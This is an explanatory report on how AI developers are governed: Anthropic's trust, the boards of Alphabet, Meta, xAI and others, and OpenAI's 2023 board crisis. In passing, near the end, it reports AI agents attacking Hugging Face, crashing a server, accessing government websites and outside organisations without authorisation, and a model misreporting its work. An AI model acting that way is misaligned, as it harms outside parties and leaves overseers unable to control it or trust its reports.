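Before the listing, loops explains, the certificate of incorporation let the chief executive break a tied board vote if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. He would have had an obvious conflict over his own dismissal, but not necessarily over a model release. If the board had split 3 to 3 on a motion to release a model early, Amodei could have decided it in favour of release. So from May 2026, one empty seat was enough to give the chief executive the deciding vote on an evenly divided board.

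Anthropic had to change the certificate again to create the Class F and Class E shares, and it may have removed the tie-break then. Its summary of the new structure on the prospectus's cover doesn't mention a tie-break, but this is weak evidence of removal because such a rule would normally appear deeper in the document. The safest course for the trustees is to keep all four seats filled.

### Who can overrule the trust?

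Anthropic designed the trust so that others could change it. Morley and colleagues, who helped to draft the arrangement, described three ways in 2023 to make a major change to the trust or its rights:

- the trustees and the stockholders agree to it;
- the trustees and the company's directors agree to it, but only until the trust gains the power to elect most of the board;
- a supermajority of stockholders votes for it, without the trustees' consent.

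The last route, an override by supermajority, was described as a "failsafe" that protects stockholders from the trustees. Anthropic justified it by saying that few experiments of this sort succeed the first time. The required supermajority was to rise as the trust gained power, so that the override would become harder to use as the stakes grew.

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not disclosed how large the supermajority was. If a few big investors could assemble it, the trust could do nothing those investors disliked. The critique did not show that they could, but it was right that Anthropic had given outsiders no way to rule this out.

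An earlier certificate of incorporation contained some of the missing numbers. According to the Longterm Wiki, an online database, changes made before November 2025 required 75% of the voting power, excluding Class T shares and non-voting preferred stock. The alternative route it lists involved majorities of the founders' stock and the preferred stock. An AI model partly wrote the entry, so it needs to be checked against the certificate before it can be relied on.

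By September 2026 the certificate had no override of this kind. It allowed Anthropic to convert the trust's Class T stock into ordinary common stock, but, according to loops, only if the trust and supermajorities of several other classes agreed. Delaware law also protects the trust. A board must normally propose a charter amendment before stockholders can vote on it, and a class of shares gets its own vote on changes that would harm its rights.

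loops presumed that an override still existed somewhere in the trust agreement, which was not public. That is possible, but Morley and colleagues had written that the certificate and the trust agreement used the same process for major changes. If Anthropic kept the two in step, it may have removed the stockholders' override from both. In that case, the trust was at its most secure in the weeks before the listing.

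The listing again changed how much control the trust has. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a long blog post on the October prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the founders "with the employees" can overrule the trust. The Class E shares fit this reading. They give employees no money and a vote only on certain limited matters, and it is hard to see why Anthropic would create them unless at least one of those matters was important.

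If Mowshowitz is right, the critics of 2024 were right that the trust can be overruled, but the threat now comes from insiders instead of investors. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, reported the worry about investors in June, before the prospectus appeared. The new voting structure makes it much less plausible that investors could overrule the trust. If the old 75% threshold still applied and counted every general vote, all the Class A holders together, with 49.9%, could not reach it without the founders. The founders, with 50.1%, would need only about half of the remaining votes.

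An override by founders and employees would matter most in a crisis like the one at OpenAI in November 2023, when the directors gave in to the campaign for Altman's return although no rule obliged them to. At Anthropic, the founders and employees might be able to win such a dispute by a formal vote. Their stock could lose value if the trust's directors slowed the company down. But they also know the models better than outsiders do, and many of them joined Anthropic because of its emphasis on safety, so they might side with the trustees.

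How easily they could do it depends on what share of employees must agree and whether the founders must be unanimous. The charter and the trust agreement should settle both points. As of early October, Anthropic had not published the trust agreement or a voting agreement that the trust appears to have signed, which loops thought might bind the trustees to choose directors in certain ways. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic filed 33 exhibits with its prospectus later that month, so some of these terms may now be public.

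Anthropic has also planned for the trust losing its Class T stock. The Standard reports that even if the stock passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. This protection is modest because those provisions require little of directors.

### Protection from investors

Anthropic justifies the trust by pointing to the externalities of AI. Normally, only stockholders can elect, remove and sue directors, so the trust is meant to act as "a different kind of stockholder" that can reward or remove directors for how they treat people who aren't stockholders.

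This argument is stronger than its equivalent at OpenAI because the trustees have no financial stake. If an early release earned stockholders an extra $3 billion, the OpenAI Foundation's share would be about $660 million. At Anthropic, each co-founder would gain about $55 million on paper and the trustees would gain nothing. Trustees can still make bad decisions because they defer to the founders or lack information.

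Before investors bought shares in November, Anthropic also warned them in its prospectus that it may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public benefit purpose, even at a near-term cost to stockholders. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*, the company added that the interests of the trust and the founders may differ from those of other stockholders, and that its structure could make an unwanted merger harder.

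However, commercial pressure can reach the board without a stockholder vote. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to buy and lease computing power and other infrastructure at about $895 billion, of which $69.8 billion falls due within a year. The company had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it could afford to hold back one model for three months, but a long slowdown would be harder to afford. Google, whose stake is worth more than $100 billion, can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, according to Rijo. Directors who voted to sell less would have to consider the risk of losing that funding, whoever had elected them.

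### Would the trust notice a dangerous release?

The trustees' independence from investors is of little use if they cannot tell when a model is dangerous. Of the first five trustees, only Christiano worked mainly on technical alignment research, and he left within a year. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but he thinks it "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trustees' backgrounds in global health, law and policy support that assessment.

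When a trust's first members are people the founders already trust, and the trustees ask the chief executive's opinion on each new member, the trustees may be slow to conclude that the founders are wrong. Anthropic would reply, correctly, that trustees hostile to the company could do a lot of damage, but the trust is most valuable when its members and the founders disagree.

The directors have a similar gap in expertise. In October 2026, the members of the Anthropic board's safety and risk committee were Narasimhan and Liddell. Narasimhan has relevant experience running a company that must prove its drugs safe before it can sell them, but neither man is an AI specialist. OpenAI's equivalent committee includes two AI researchers and has explicit power to halt a release. The published accounts of Anthropic's committee mention no such power.

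They also mention no duty to bring a release to the board. The trust is entitled to advance notice of certain actions. The two examples in loops are a transfer of a sufficiently capable model and a transfer of a majority of the company's shares, neither of which resembles an ordinary product launch. In 2023, Anthropic said it did not expect the trust to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. It wanted the trust to concentrate on extreme risks, for instance by ensuring that leaders have reasons to test future models carefully.

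If a model released as an ordinary commercial decision turns out to be dangerous, it may by then be too late for a vote. Under earlier versions of Anthropic's safety framework, the trustees received reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before its release, but the company can rewrite that framework, as it did in 2026.

The four Class T directors could require board approval before Anthropic releases any model above a certain level of capability. A board may reserve any decision for its own approval, so with all four seats filled, they could pass this rule by 4 votes to 3.

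## Who represents the public on the boards of Google, Meta and xAI?

Nobody on these boards has the job of representing the public. Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Microsoft are ordinary for-profit corporations, and xAI, which began as a public benefit corporation, gave up that status in 2024. None of them has a foundation or trust above its board. Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, says its mission is to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity", but Alphabet's directors have no legal duty to pursue it. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) discusses this mission alongside similar promises by OpenAI and Anthropic.

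### Alphabet: two founders and a new risk committee

Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold 27.4% and 25.3% of Alphabet's votes, according to Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026). Their Class B shares carry ten votes each, while Class A shares carry one and Class C shares none. Together they hold 52.7% of the votes, enough to elect or remove every director. If they disagreed, the other shareholders would decide.

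Seven of the ten directors are independent. The other three are Page, Brin and the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. In choosing candidates, the board looks for people who can represent the "best interests of our shareholders as a whole".

In October 2025 Alphabet's board created a Risk and Compliance Committee to help it oversee legal, policy, reputational and operational risks, including AI "as needed". The committee met once that year. It can investigate whatever it thinks necessary, with full access to Alphabet's records, facilities and employees. Under its charter, *Risk and Compliance Committee*, it also reviews whether the company has enough staff to manage these risks. Alphabet's summary of the committee's responsibilities does not mention approving or stopping a model's release.

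A commentary on the change, Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Is Rethinking Board Risk Oversight. Should You as Well?*, argues from experience at another company that a separate committee helps by giving directors time for risk that finance would otherwise take up. Alphabet may gain less from this, because the same three directors, Roger Ferguson, Marty Chávez and Robin Washington, make up both its Audit Committee and its new risk committee. All three hold senior posts at investment firms or in corporate management. The board's chair, John Hennessy, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, is on neither committee but can attend their meetings, which Alphabet opens to all directors.

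Managers make the decisions about individual models. In the February 2025 version of its safety framework, Google DeepMind listed its AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, and its Responsibility and Safety Council among the bodies that might review its plans when a model neared a dangerous level of capability. Alphabet told shareholders in 2026 that the internal committees overseeing AI risk "include members of Google's senior management and our Board". Pichai is both a senior manager and a board member, so this statement does not show that an independent director takes part.

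### Two failed attempts to give outsiders a say at Google

Google has twice considered giving people outside its management some influence over AI. In March 2019 it announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, a group of eight outsiders who were to meet four times that year to discuss difficult issues such as facial recognition. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, declined to serve. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it.

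The council could only advise, and Google could end it without anyone's consent. The episode also shows how hard it is to choose people to speak for "the public" when the public is divided. Google had presumably picked James to include a conservative voice, and many employees found the choice unacceptable.

The second attempt, at DeepMind, would have gone much further. DeepMind was an independent London company until Google bought it in 2014. Its founders secured a promise of an ethics board as part of the sale, but Google never published the members' names. Over the following years, DeepMind's leaders negotiated for a separate legal structure of the kind nonprofits use, arguing that a single corporation should not control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks in 2021 and merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, in 2023.

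DeepMind's founders were in a weak position because they had already sold the company. A parent that owns all of a subsidiary's shares chooses the subsidiary's directors and gains little by giving up that right. Anthropic's founders planned for their trust early, when investors could accept it or put their money elsewhere. Google later invested in Anthropic and now has a large stake in a company with roughly the kind of protection it would not give DeepMind.

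### Meta: one founder with a majority

Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's founder, board chair and chief executive. Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026) describes Meta as a controlled company because he holds a majority of the votes. In PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, shareholders campaigning for equal voting rights say he holds more than 61% of the votes but only 14% of the economic interest.

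Meta has chosen to have a majority of independent directors, although stock-exchange rules would let it do without one. Eleven of the twelve directors elected in 2026 count as independent. Several run companies that do business with Meta. Patrick Collison's Stripe, for example, processes payments for it, and Dana White's Ultimate Fighting Championship has a sponsorship deal with it. Meta's board concluded that these ties do not interfere with the directors' judgement. Even if the board is right, Zuckerberg can decline to re-elect any director who opposes him.

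Two committees, both created in June 2025, deal with AI:

- The audit and privacy committee oversees "product compliance", which includes generative AI, cybersecurity and young people's wellbeing. It also handles the accounts, taxes and a privacy programme that federal regulators require. It met five times in 2025.
- The risk and strategy committee advises the board on balancing growth against risk. Its four members are the investors Charles Songhurst, Marc Andreessen and John Arnold, and White. It met twice.

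A committee that checks whether a product complies with the law may have little to do when a model is dangerous but legal. The risk and strategy committee could consider such dangers, but Meta describes that committee's duties mainly in terms of business priorities and opportunities.

Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, a team of company leaders reviews the remaining risk in a model and can approve its release, ask for more testing or require more safeguards. Meta also has an Oversight Board, but it mainly reviews decisions about users' posts.

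### xAI, Microsoft and Mistral

Elon Musk incorporated xAI in Nevada in March 2023 as a public benefit corporation, with himself as the only director. The company had dropped that status by May 2024, about ten weeks after Musk first sued OpenAI for putting profit ahead of its mission. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) grouped xAI with OpenAI and Anthropic as companies whose structures reflected concern about AI safety, although xAI was legally an ordinary corporation by the time the article appeared.

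xAI merged with the social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought the combined business in February 2026. SpaceX's directors therefore have the final say over xAI's models. Musk chairs that board and holds most of SpaceX's votes. Its long-serving members include SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, and the investor Antonio Gracias. These directors have to oversee rockets and satellites as well as AI, and none of them sits there on behalf of the public.

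Unlike the others, Microsoft has no controlling founder. Each share has one vote and no shareholder is close to holding a majority, so investors could in principle replace the board. The board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee oversees Microsoft's work on responsible AI. Under the framework Microsoft published in 2025, executive officers or their delegates make the final decision on deploying a model with dangerous capabilities.

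Mistral, the best-known French developer, is a private company whose legal form lets its founders and investors write most of their own governance rules. ASML, a Dutch manufacturer of chip-making machines, invested €1.3 billion in September 2025 and received an investor seat on Mistral's strategic committee.

### What shareholder votes have achieved

Some investors have sought formal board oversight of AI through shareholder proposals. In 2026 the pension plan of the United Church of Canada and its co-filers asked Alphabet to add oversight of AI, including its risks to the human rights of users and others, to the Audit Committee's charter. They complained that Alphabet had removed civil and human rights from its committee charters when it reorganised the committees in October 2025. The board replied that all ten directors already oversee AI, "not just a single committee", and that its existing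 charters were flexible enough.

All ten shareholder proposals at Alphabet's 2026 meeting failed. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) analyzes the results and estimates how the vote would have gone without the Class B shares, assuming those shares were all voted as the board recommended. The table shows the proposals related to AI or founder control.

| Proposal at Alphabet | 2025 | 2026 | 2026 without Class B (estimate) |
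|---|---|---|---|
| AI oversight in the Audit Committee's charter | Not on the ballot | 3.73% | 11.5% |
| Report on AI-generated misinformation | Not on the ballot | 9.26% | 28.6% |
| Report on oversight of data used for AI | 12.31% | 12.21% | 37.6% |
| One vote per share | 30.63% | 31.10% | 95.9% |

The proposal on board oversight would have failed even without the founders' votes. Almost nine in ten of the other votes went against it, perhaps because investors accepted that the full board was already dealing with AI. It also received less than 5% of all votes, the minimum that US securities rules set for resubmitting a proposal after its first vote, so Alphabet may be able to keep a similar one off the ballot in 2027.

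The founders' own votes decided whether they would keep their extra votes. If the estimate is even roughly right, nearly all the other shareholders want equal voting and cannot get it. The founders' votes also raise the totals in director elections. Hennessy was re-elected with 85% of the vote, but his estimated support without Class B was only about 54%.

Voting power is even more lopsided at Meta. Meta (2026) counted 1.76 billion Class A shares and 342 million Class B shares present at its May meeting. Class B shares have ten votes each, so they carried about 66% of the votes present. A proposal backed by every Class A share would have received only 34% if the Class B holders opposed it. Shareholders rejected all the outside proposals, including one for a report on how Meta oversees the data it uses for AI, according to Barchart's *Meta Platforms investors reject proposals as Zuckerberg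 bets big on AI* (2026).

Even if a shareholder proposal had won, directors could usually have declined to act on it. Losing votes can still have some influence. In 2023 a proposal for a risk oversight committee at Alphabet won 8.40% of the vote, according to ICCR (2023), a coalition of faith-based investors. Alphabet created such a committee in 2025, but nothing shows that the vote was the reason, and the 2026 campaigners thought the reorganisation had made oversight of human rights worse.

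Investors who dislike founder control could refuse to buy the shares, but few do. Lichtenberg reports that 41% of companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Technology companies with such structures have outperformed comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, so investors who refused to buy could have missed higher returns.

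### Is an ordinary board good enough?

A conventional board has the advantage of a clear task. Its directors answer to shareholders, who can measure the results and sue if directors ignore serious breaches of the law. Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance several interests, so they can justify nearly any decision by pointing to one of them.

Directors face a real threat of lawsuits. Campaigners for equal voting at Meta point to a $190 million settlement of claims that its directors failed to oversee illegal harvesting of users' data. Shareholders brought that case on the company's behalf, and in such suits the money normally goes to the company rather than to the users whose data was at issue.

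A large company may also have more reason to be careful than a small one. In the earlier example, an early release earned $3 billion but carried a 1% risk of a $500 billion catastrophe, of which the developer could lose only $50 billion. Alphabet earned a profit of $132 billion in 2025, so it could pay for the whole catastrophe from less than four years' profits. If courts made it do so, the expected cost of an early release would be $5 billion, and directors who cared only about shareholders should wait.

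This argument fails if the company expects to pay for less than 60% of the damage, because the expected cost then falls below $3 billion. That seems likely for many of the worst risks. Victims might be unable to prove that a particular model caused the harm, or a court might blame the person who misused it. Some catastrophes would be too large for any company to pay for. An ordinary board therefore has good reasons to prevent harms that the law will make the company pay for, but much weaker reasons to prevent the rest.

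Founder control means that no investor could dismiss Zuckerberg for delaying a model at great cost to Meta's profits, but also that no one could overrule him if he released it early. He owns 14% of the company, so he would receive about $420 million of the extra $3 billion. The public's protection at Meta therefore depends heavily on the judgement of one person with a large financial interest in the outcome.

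Fan and Nguyen propose a law requiring AI startups to have a safety committee on the board. Neither Alphabet's nor Meta's board committees clearly examine AI safety on a regular basis now. Extending the law to companies such as these would ensure that some directors did, but it would not change whose interests those directors serve.

Lévesque doubts that the special structures at OpenAI and Anthropic make much difference, because all the leading developers need vast amounts of money and "ultimately move to the beat of the market". If she is right, the public loses little from having no representative at Alphabet or Meta. But OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release without the consent of the company's board, and Anthropic's trustees can replace most of its directors without asking investors. At Alphabet, Meta and xAI, nobody independent of management and the founders has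 comparable power.

### How the developers compare

A corporation's full board can normally stop a release by majority vote. The last column shows who else can do so.

| Developer | Who elects the board | Board committee for AI safety | Who else may stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | Safety and Security Committee, part of the Foundation's board | That committee; company leaders |
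| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of seven; the founders control the vote on the other three | Safety and risk committee | Company leaders |
| Alphabet | Shareholders; Page and Brin hold 52.7% of votes | Risk and Compliance Committee, "as needed" | Google's leaders and Google DeepMind's internal councils |
| Meta | Shareholders; Zuckerberg holds a majority of votes | Audit and privacy committee, for compliance | Company leaders |
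| xAI | SpaceX's shareholders; Musk holds most votes | No dedicated committee known | Company leaders |
| Microsoft | Shareholders; nobody has control | Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee | Executive officers or their delegates |
| Mistral | Founders and investors, under the company's own rules | No dedicated committee known | Company leaders |

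## Have these boards changed what their companies did?

OpenAI's board has changed what the company did, at least a little. The chair of its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has testified that the committee delayed some models. The boldest use of a board's power at any of these companies, OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023, lasted four days. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their own work, but the executives who explained OpenAI's decisions gave no sign that directors had pressured them to do so.

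### What would count as evidence

Good evidence that a board changed what its company did would be a decision by the board, a committee or a trust that visibly altered the company's actions, and that management opposed or would not have made by itself. For example, directors might delay a model's release for more testing when managers want to release it. If the managers already wanted to wait, the board's agreement would change nothing, so a company's careful behavior doesn't by itself show that its board had an effect.

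This test can miss real influence. Managers who expect the board to refuse may never ask for permission, so there is no vote to find. Boards also deliberate in private. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, says in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" because companies have to publish so little.

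The SSC comes closest to passing. In *Who is Zico Kolter?*, a late 2025 interview in The Independent, Kolter declined to say whether his committee had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. About six months later, in the trial testimony described earlier, he disclosed two formal requests for a delay and some informal delays. Managers would presumably have released those models sooner without the committee's intervention.

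The strength of this evidence depends on which models the SSC delayed, for how long, and why, which Kolter did not say in the published testimony. A two-month delay because the SSC thought a model was dangerous and the chief executive disagreed would be much stronger evidence than a week's wait for a missing test result, which is ordinary diligence. Kolter said that nobody had pushed back, so the SSC has shown that managers listen to it, but not that it could prevail over their objections.

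### OpenAI's five days in November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board clashed with management in 2023. Its six members were Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president and board chair; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. The board could dismiss the chief executive by majority vote, and no investor could remove its directors.

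- Friday, 17 November: Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman and removed him from the board. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned that evening. The public announcement said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, heard the news only shortly before the public did.
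- Saturday, 18 November: Investors pressed the board to take Altman back. OpenAI's chief operating officer told employees that the dismissal had nothing to do with malfeasance or with the company's safety practices.
- Sunday, 19 November: Altman returned to the office to negotiate, but the talks failed. The board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming service Twitch. Late that night Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI laboratory.
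- Monday, 20 November: Employees threatened in an open letter to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors resigned. More than 700 of about 770 signed it. Murati was among them, and so was Sutskever, who said that he regretted his part in the dismissal.
- Tuesday, 21 November: The directors agreed to bring Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers joined him.

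The three outside directors gave up because they no longer thought they could run the company, or at least not a company worth running. They still held three of the four remaining seats after Sutskever changed his mind, and nobody had found a legal flaw in what the directors had done.

### Two accounts of the dismissal

Toner gave her fullest explanation in May 2024, on the podcast *The TED AI Show*. She said Altman had withheld information from the board for years and in some cases lied to it. By her account, the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's startup fund and had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes several times. She also said he had tried to remove her from the board after she published a research paper he disliked. Sutskever later testified in Musk's lawsuit that he had sent the outside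 directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying.

OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the directors had acted hastily and given Altman no chance to respond. Altman then rejoined the board. Toner and McCauley criticised him in *The Economist* that May, and Taylor and Summers replied there that they had found him forthcoming.

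WilmerHale was independent of Altman, but it worked for directors who had replaced the ones it was investigating, and OpenAI did not publish the full report. Even so, WilmerHale's main finding is compatible with Toner's account, because a board can dismiss a chief executive over honesty without disagreeing with him about any particular model. If Toner is right about the safety processes, the dishonesty was itself a safety problem, since directors cannot oversee safety if they cannot trust what they are told about it.

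### Why a valid legal power failed

The directors controlled who was chief executive, but not the people who built the models or the computers that ran them. According to *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, a survey in the *Harvard Law Review*, Altman returned because of Microsoft, which was both an investor and a supplier, and because OpenAI could not replace its workforce.

Microsoft's offer to hire the employees made their threat to resign believable. All 700 could move together, keep working with Altman and continue much the same research, instead of each having to find a new job. They also had money at stake, since many expected to sell shares soon at a valuation of about $86 billion, and a collapse would have ruined that sale.

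Microsoft had offered to hire OpenAI's staff, and if the directors had held firm on dismissing Altman, most of the staff would probably have rebuilt the project there. Microsoft's directors had no duty to OpenAI's mission, so the dismissal would have stood legally but protected nobody. A nonprofit board can accept the destruction of its company if that serves the mission, but here the technology would have survived without the board's oversight.

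The directors also weakened their position by not securing the loyalty of an interim chief executive and by giving employees almost no details of what Altman had done. They may have had legal reasons for saying so little, but employees had to choose between a leader they knew and an accusation they could not assess. The board might have kept more of the staff if it had published a record of specific complaints.

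Fan and Nguyen trace what they call a "management coup" to OpenAI's pairing of a nonprofit with a for-profit. In an analysis that Board Agenda summarised in December 2023, the law professor Roberto Tallarita concluded that a company serious about a social purpose has to constrain both its investors and its executives. OpenAI had weakened its investors' legal rights but done little about its dependence on Altman and Microsoft. Tallarita also argued that, besides independence, directors need reasons to pursue the social goal, which could include outside scrutiny of their decisions.

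By the test above, the dismissal was a board decision that management opposed, but its intended effect did not last. It did keep Altman off the board for almost four months, and OpenAI later made promises about governance that addressed questions the crisis had raised. Directors at other developers also learned not to dismiss a popular chief executive without first working out who will stay.

### Who decided on OpenAI's slowdowns in 2026?

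After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

OpenAI described these sacrifices as "great cost and delays to frontier research" in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored.

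OpenAI wrote in that post that "we" had slowed down, without mentioning its board or the SSC. According to eWeek, Jakob Pachocki, the chief scientist, and Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research, presented the measures to reporters. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI later said the SSC would oversee the investigation of the attack.

A decision earlier that summer is better evidence of how well oversight was working. On 27 June, OpenAI's incident responders connected suspicious activity by the agents with the test they were running, but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched the server and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, a few days before the attack. A longer pause might have prevented the attack, and a safety committee could have insisted on one even if managers were reluctant. Not For Private Gain could not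 find out whether the SSC had any part in these choices.

Under OpenAI's new rules, staff are expected to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it is false. Part-time directors could not make such decisions themselves, but they could insist that the company keep the rule and ask for a record of each time staff used it.

OpenAI's Astra model raised the different question of whether to release a model that was unusually good at cyberattacks. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level in its safety framework. By 1 September, the company had concluded that it had reached that level. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that only a small group of testers would at first get the model's most advanced cyber capabilities.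 In OpenAI's own tests, the version for general release refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with forbidden cyber work, compared with 59% for the previous model.

OpenAI said it believed these safeguards were sufficient for release. If OpenAI followed its safety framework, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) reviewed that judgement, but the company did not say whether the committee had asked for the safeguards, tightened them or accepted them as proposed.

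Later in September, OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation. It then cancelled the planned October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, attributed the decision to concerns raised by the company's researchers. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and accurately telling users what work it had done. The model was less likely than earlier ones to give up on difficult tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that improvement against the risk of unauthorised actions.

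Neither article mentions a director. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credited OpenAI for a "seemingly unilateral" decision but objected to a private company making it.

Managers had their own reasons to be cautious. The Hugging Face attack had embarrassed the company, Altman was publicly calling for a slower pace, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1. Employees were worried too. Korbak, Wang and Balesni report in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that 394 of them signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". OpenAI's employees had defeated a board that was trying to restrain management in 2023, but by 2026 many of them wanted more restraint, which may have done more to slow OpenAI than any director did.

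The SSC could still have had influence in private. Managers who know that a committee can stop a release have a reason to withdraw a weak candidate before the committee sees it. But Kolter testified in May, so the delays he described cannot be any of the decisions of that summer and autumn. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose, in its first annual report on the mission, when and how the committee has used its powers. The case for the SSC's influence would be much stronger if the dates showed, for example, that it asked for a delay a week before managers announced one.

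The SSC also needs people to tell it about problems. Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni worked on safety at OpenAI until the company dismissed them in October 2026. In an open letter addressed to the SSC among others, they wrote that OpenAI's handling of their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts. This is one side of a dispute, but if they are right, the SSC will hear less about future problems, whatever its legal powers.

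### Anthropic's pauses and its abandoned pledge

Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during tests. In August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Crediting the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) with these pauses would require evidence that the trustees or the directors they elected had asked for them, or that managers had wanted to carry on.

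The trust has some influence on such matters. According to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*, the trustees advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions about AI risk. Anthropic (2026) describes the trust as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI. But an adviser whom managers may ignore is a much weaker check than a director with a vote. Outsiders also can't easily detect good advice, because managers who take it announce the result as their own decision.

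Appointments are easier to observe than changes in what a company does. In 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust appointed Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs as trustees. These appointments may affect later decisions, but they do not show that the company has acted differently so far. The trustees can also describe their own work in the closing commentary of Anthropic's 2026 *Public Benefit Report* (Anthropic, 2026).

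The board's role is clearer in the February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that under the old policy, Anthropic would stop training if a model became capable enough, unless it could be sure the model would be safe. The new policy replaced that pledge with more flexible responses.

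Under the old policy, the board had to approve any change after consulting the trust. If Anthropic followed this procedure, the directors approved the removal of the pledge, and the trustees had a chance to object beforehand. Semafor quotes an unnamed "board member" who defended the change as a way to avoid "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

Committing in advance is useful because one expects to be tempted later. A pledge to stop training is easy to make while the dangerous model is years away, but it becomes harder to keep once the model exists and competitors are close. A mission-minded board might be expected to defend such a pledge against managers who found it inconvenient, but Anthropic's board seems to have let the company drop it.

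There is also a safety argument for the change. One Anthropic executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". If Anthropic stopped and a less careful company took the lead, the world might be no safer, and Anthropic would have less influence over how others build AI. This argument suits a company that wants to keep selling its models, but it may still be right. A director who cared only about the public could have voted for the new policy. The board did not preserve the strictest limit on the company, but that does not show that its directors put profit first.

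Six months later Anthropic paused some of its work even though the old pledge was no longer in place. That is mildly reassuring about its managers, but it is weak evidence of how they would behave if a pause had to last a year and meant losing their lead.

The table applies the test from the start of this section to each decision.

| Decision | Who made or announced it | Did managers resist? | Effect |
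|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's dismissal, 2023 | Four of OpenAI's six directors | Yes | Reversed after four days |
| Two delayed models, by May 2026 | The SSC | No, according to Kolter | Later releases; length unknown |
| OpenAI's training pauses, 2026 | OpenAI's executives | No sign of it | Two weeks or more of lost training |
| Limits on Astra's cyber capabilities | OpenAI | No sign of it | Full capabilities for only a few users at first |
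| Cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI's head of safety systems | No sign of it | No release in October |
| Anthropic's pauses, 2026 | Anthropic | Unknown | Several weeks of reduced work |
| Rewrite of Anthropic's safety framework | Anthropic, under a rule requiring board approval | No, they argued for it | The pledge to pause disappeared |

### Do financial interests always win?

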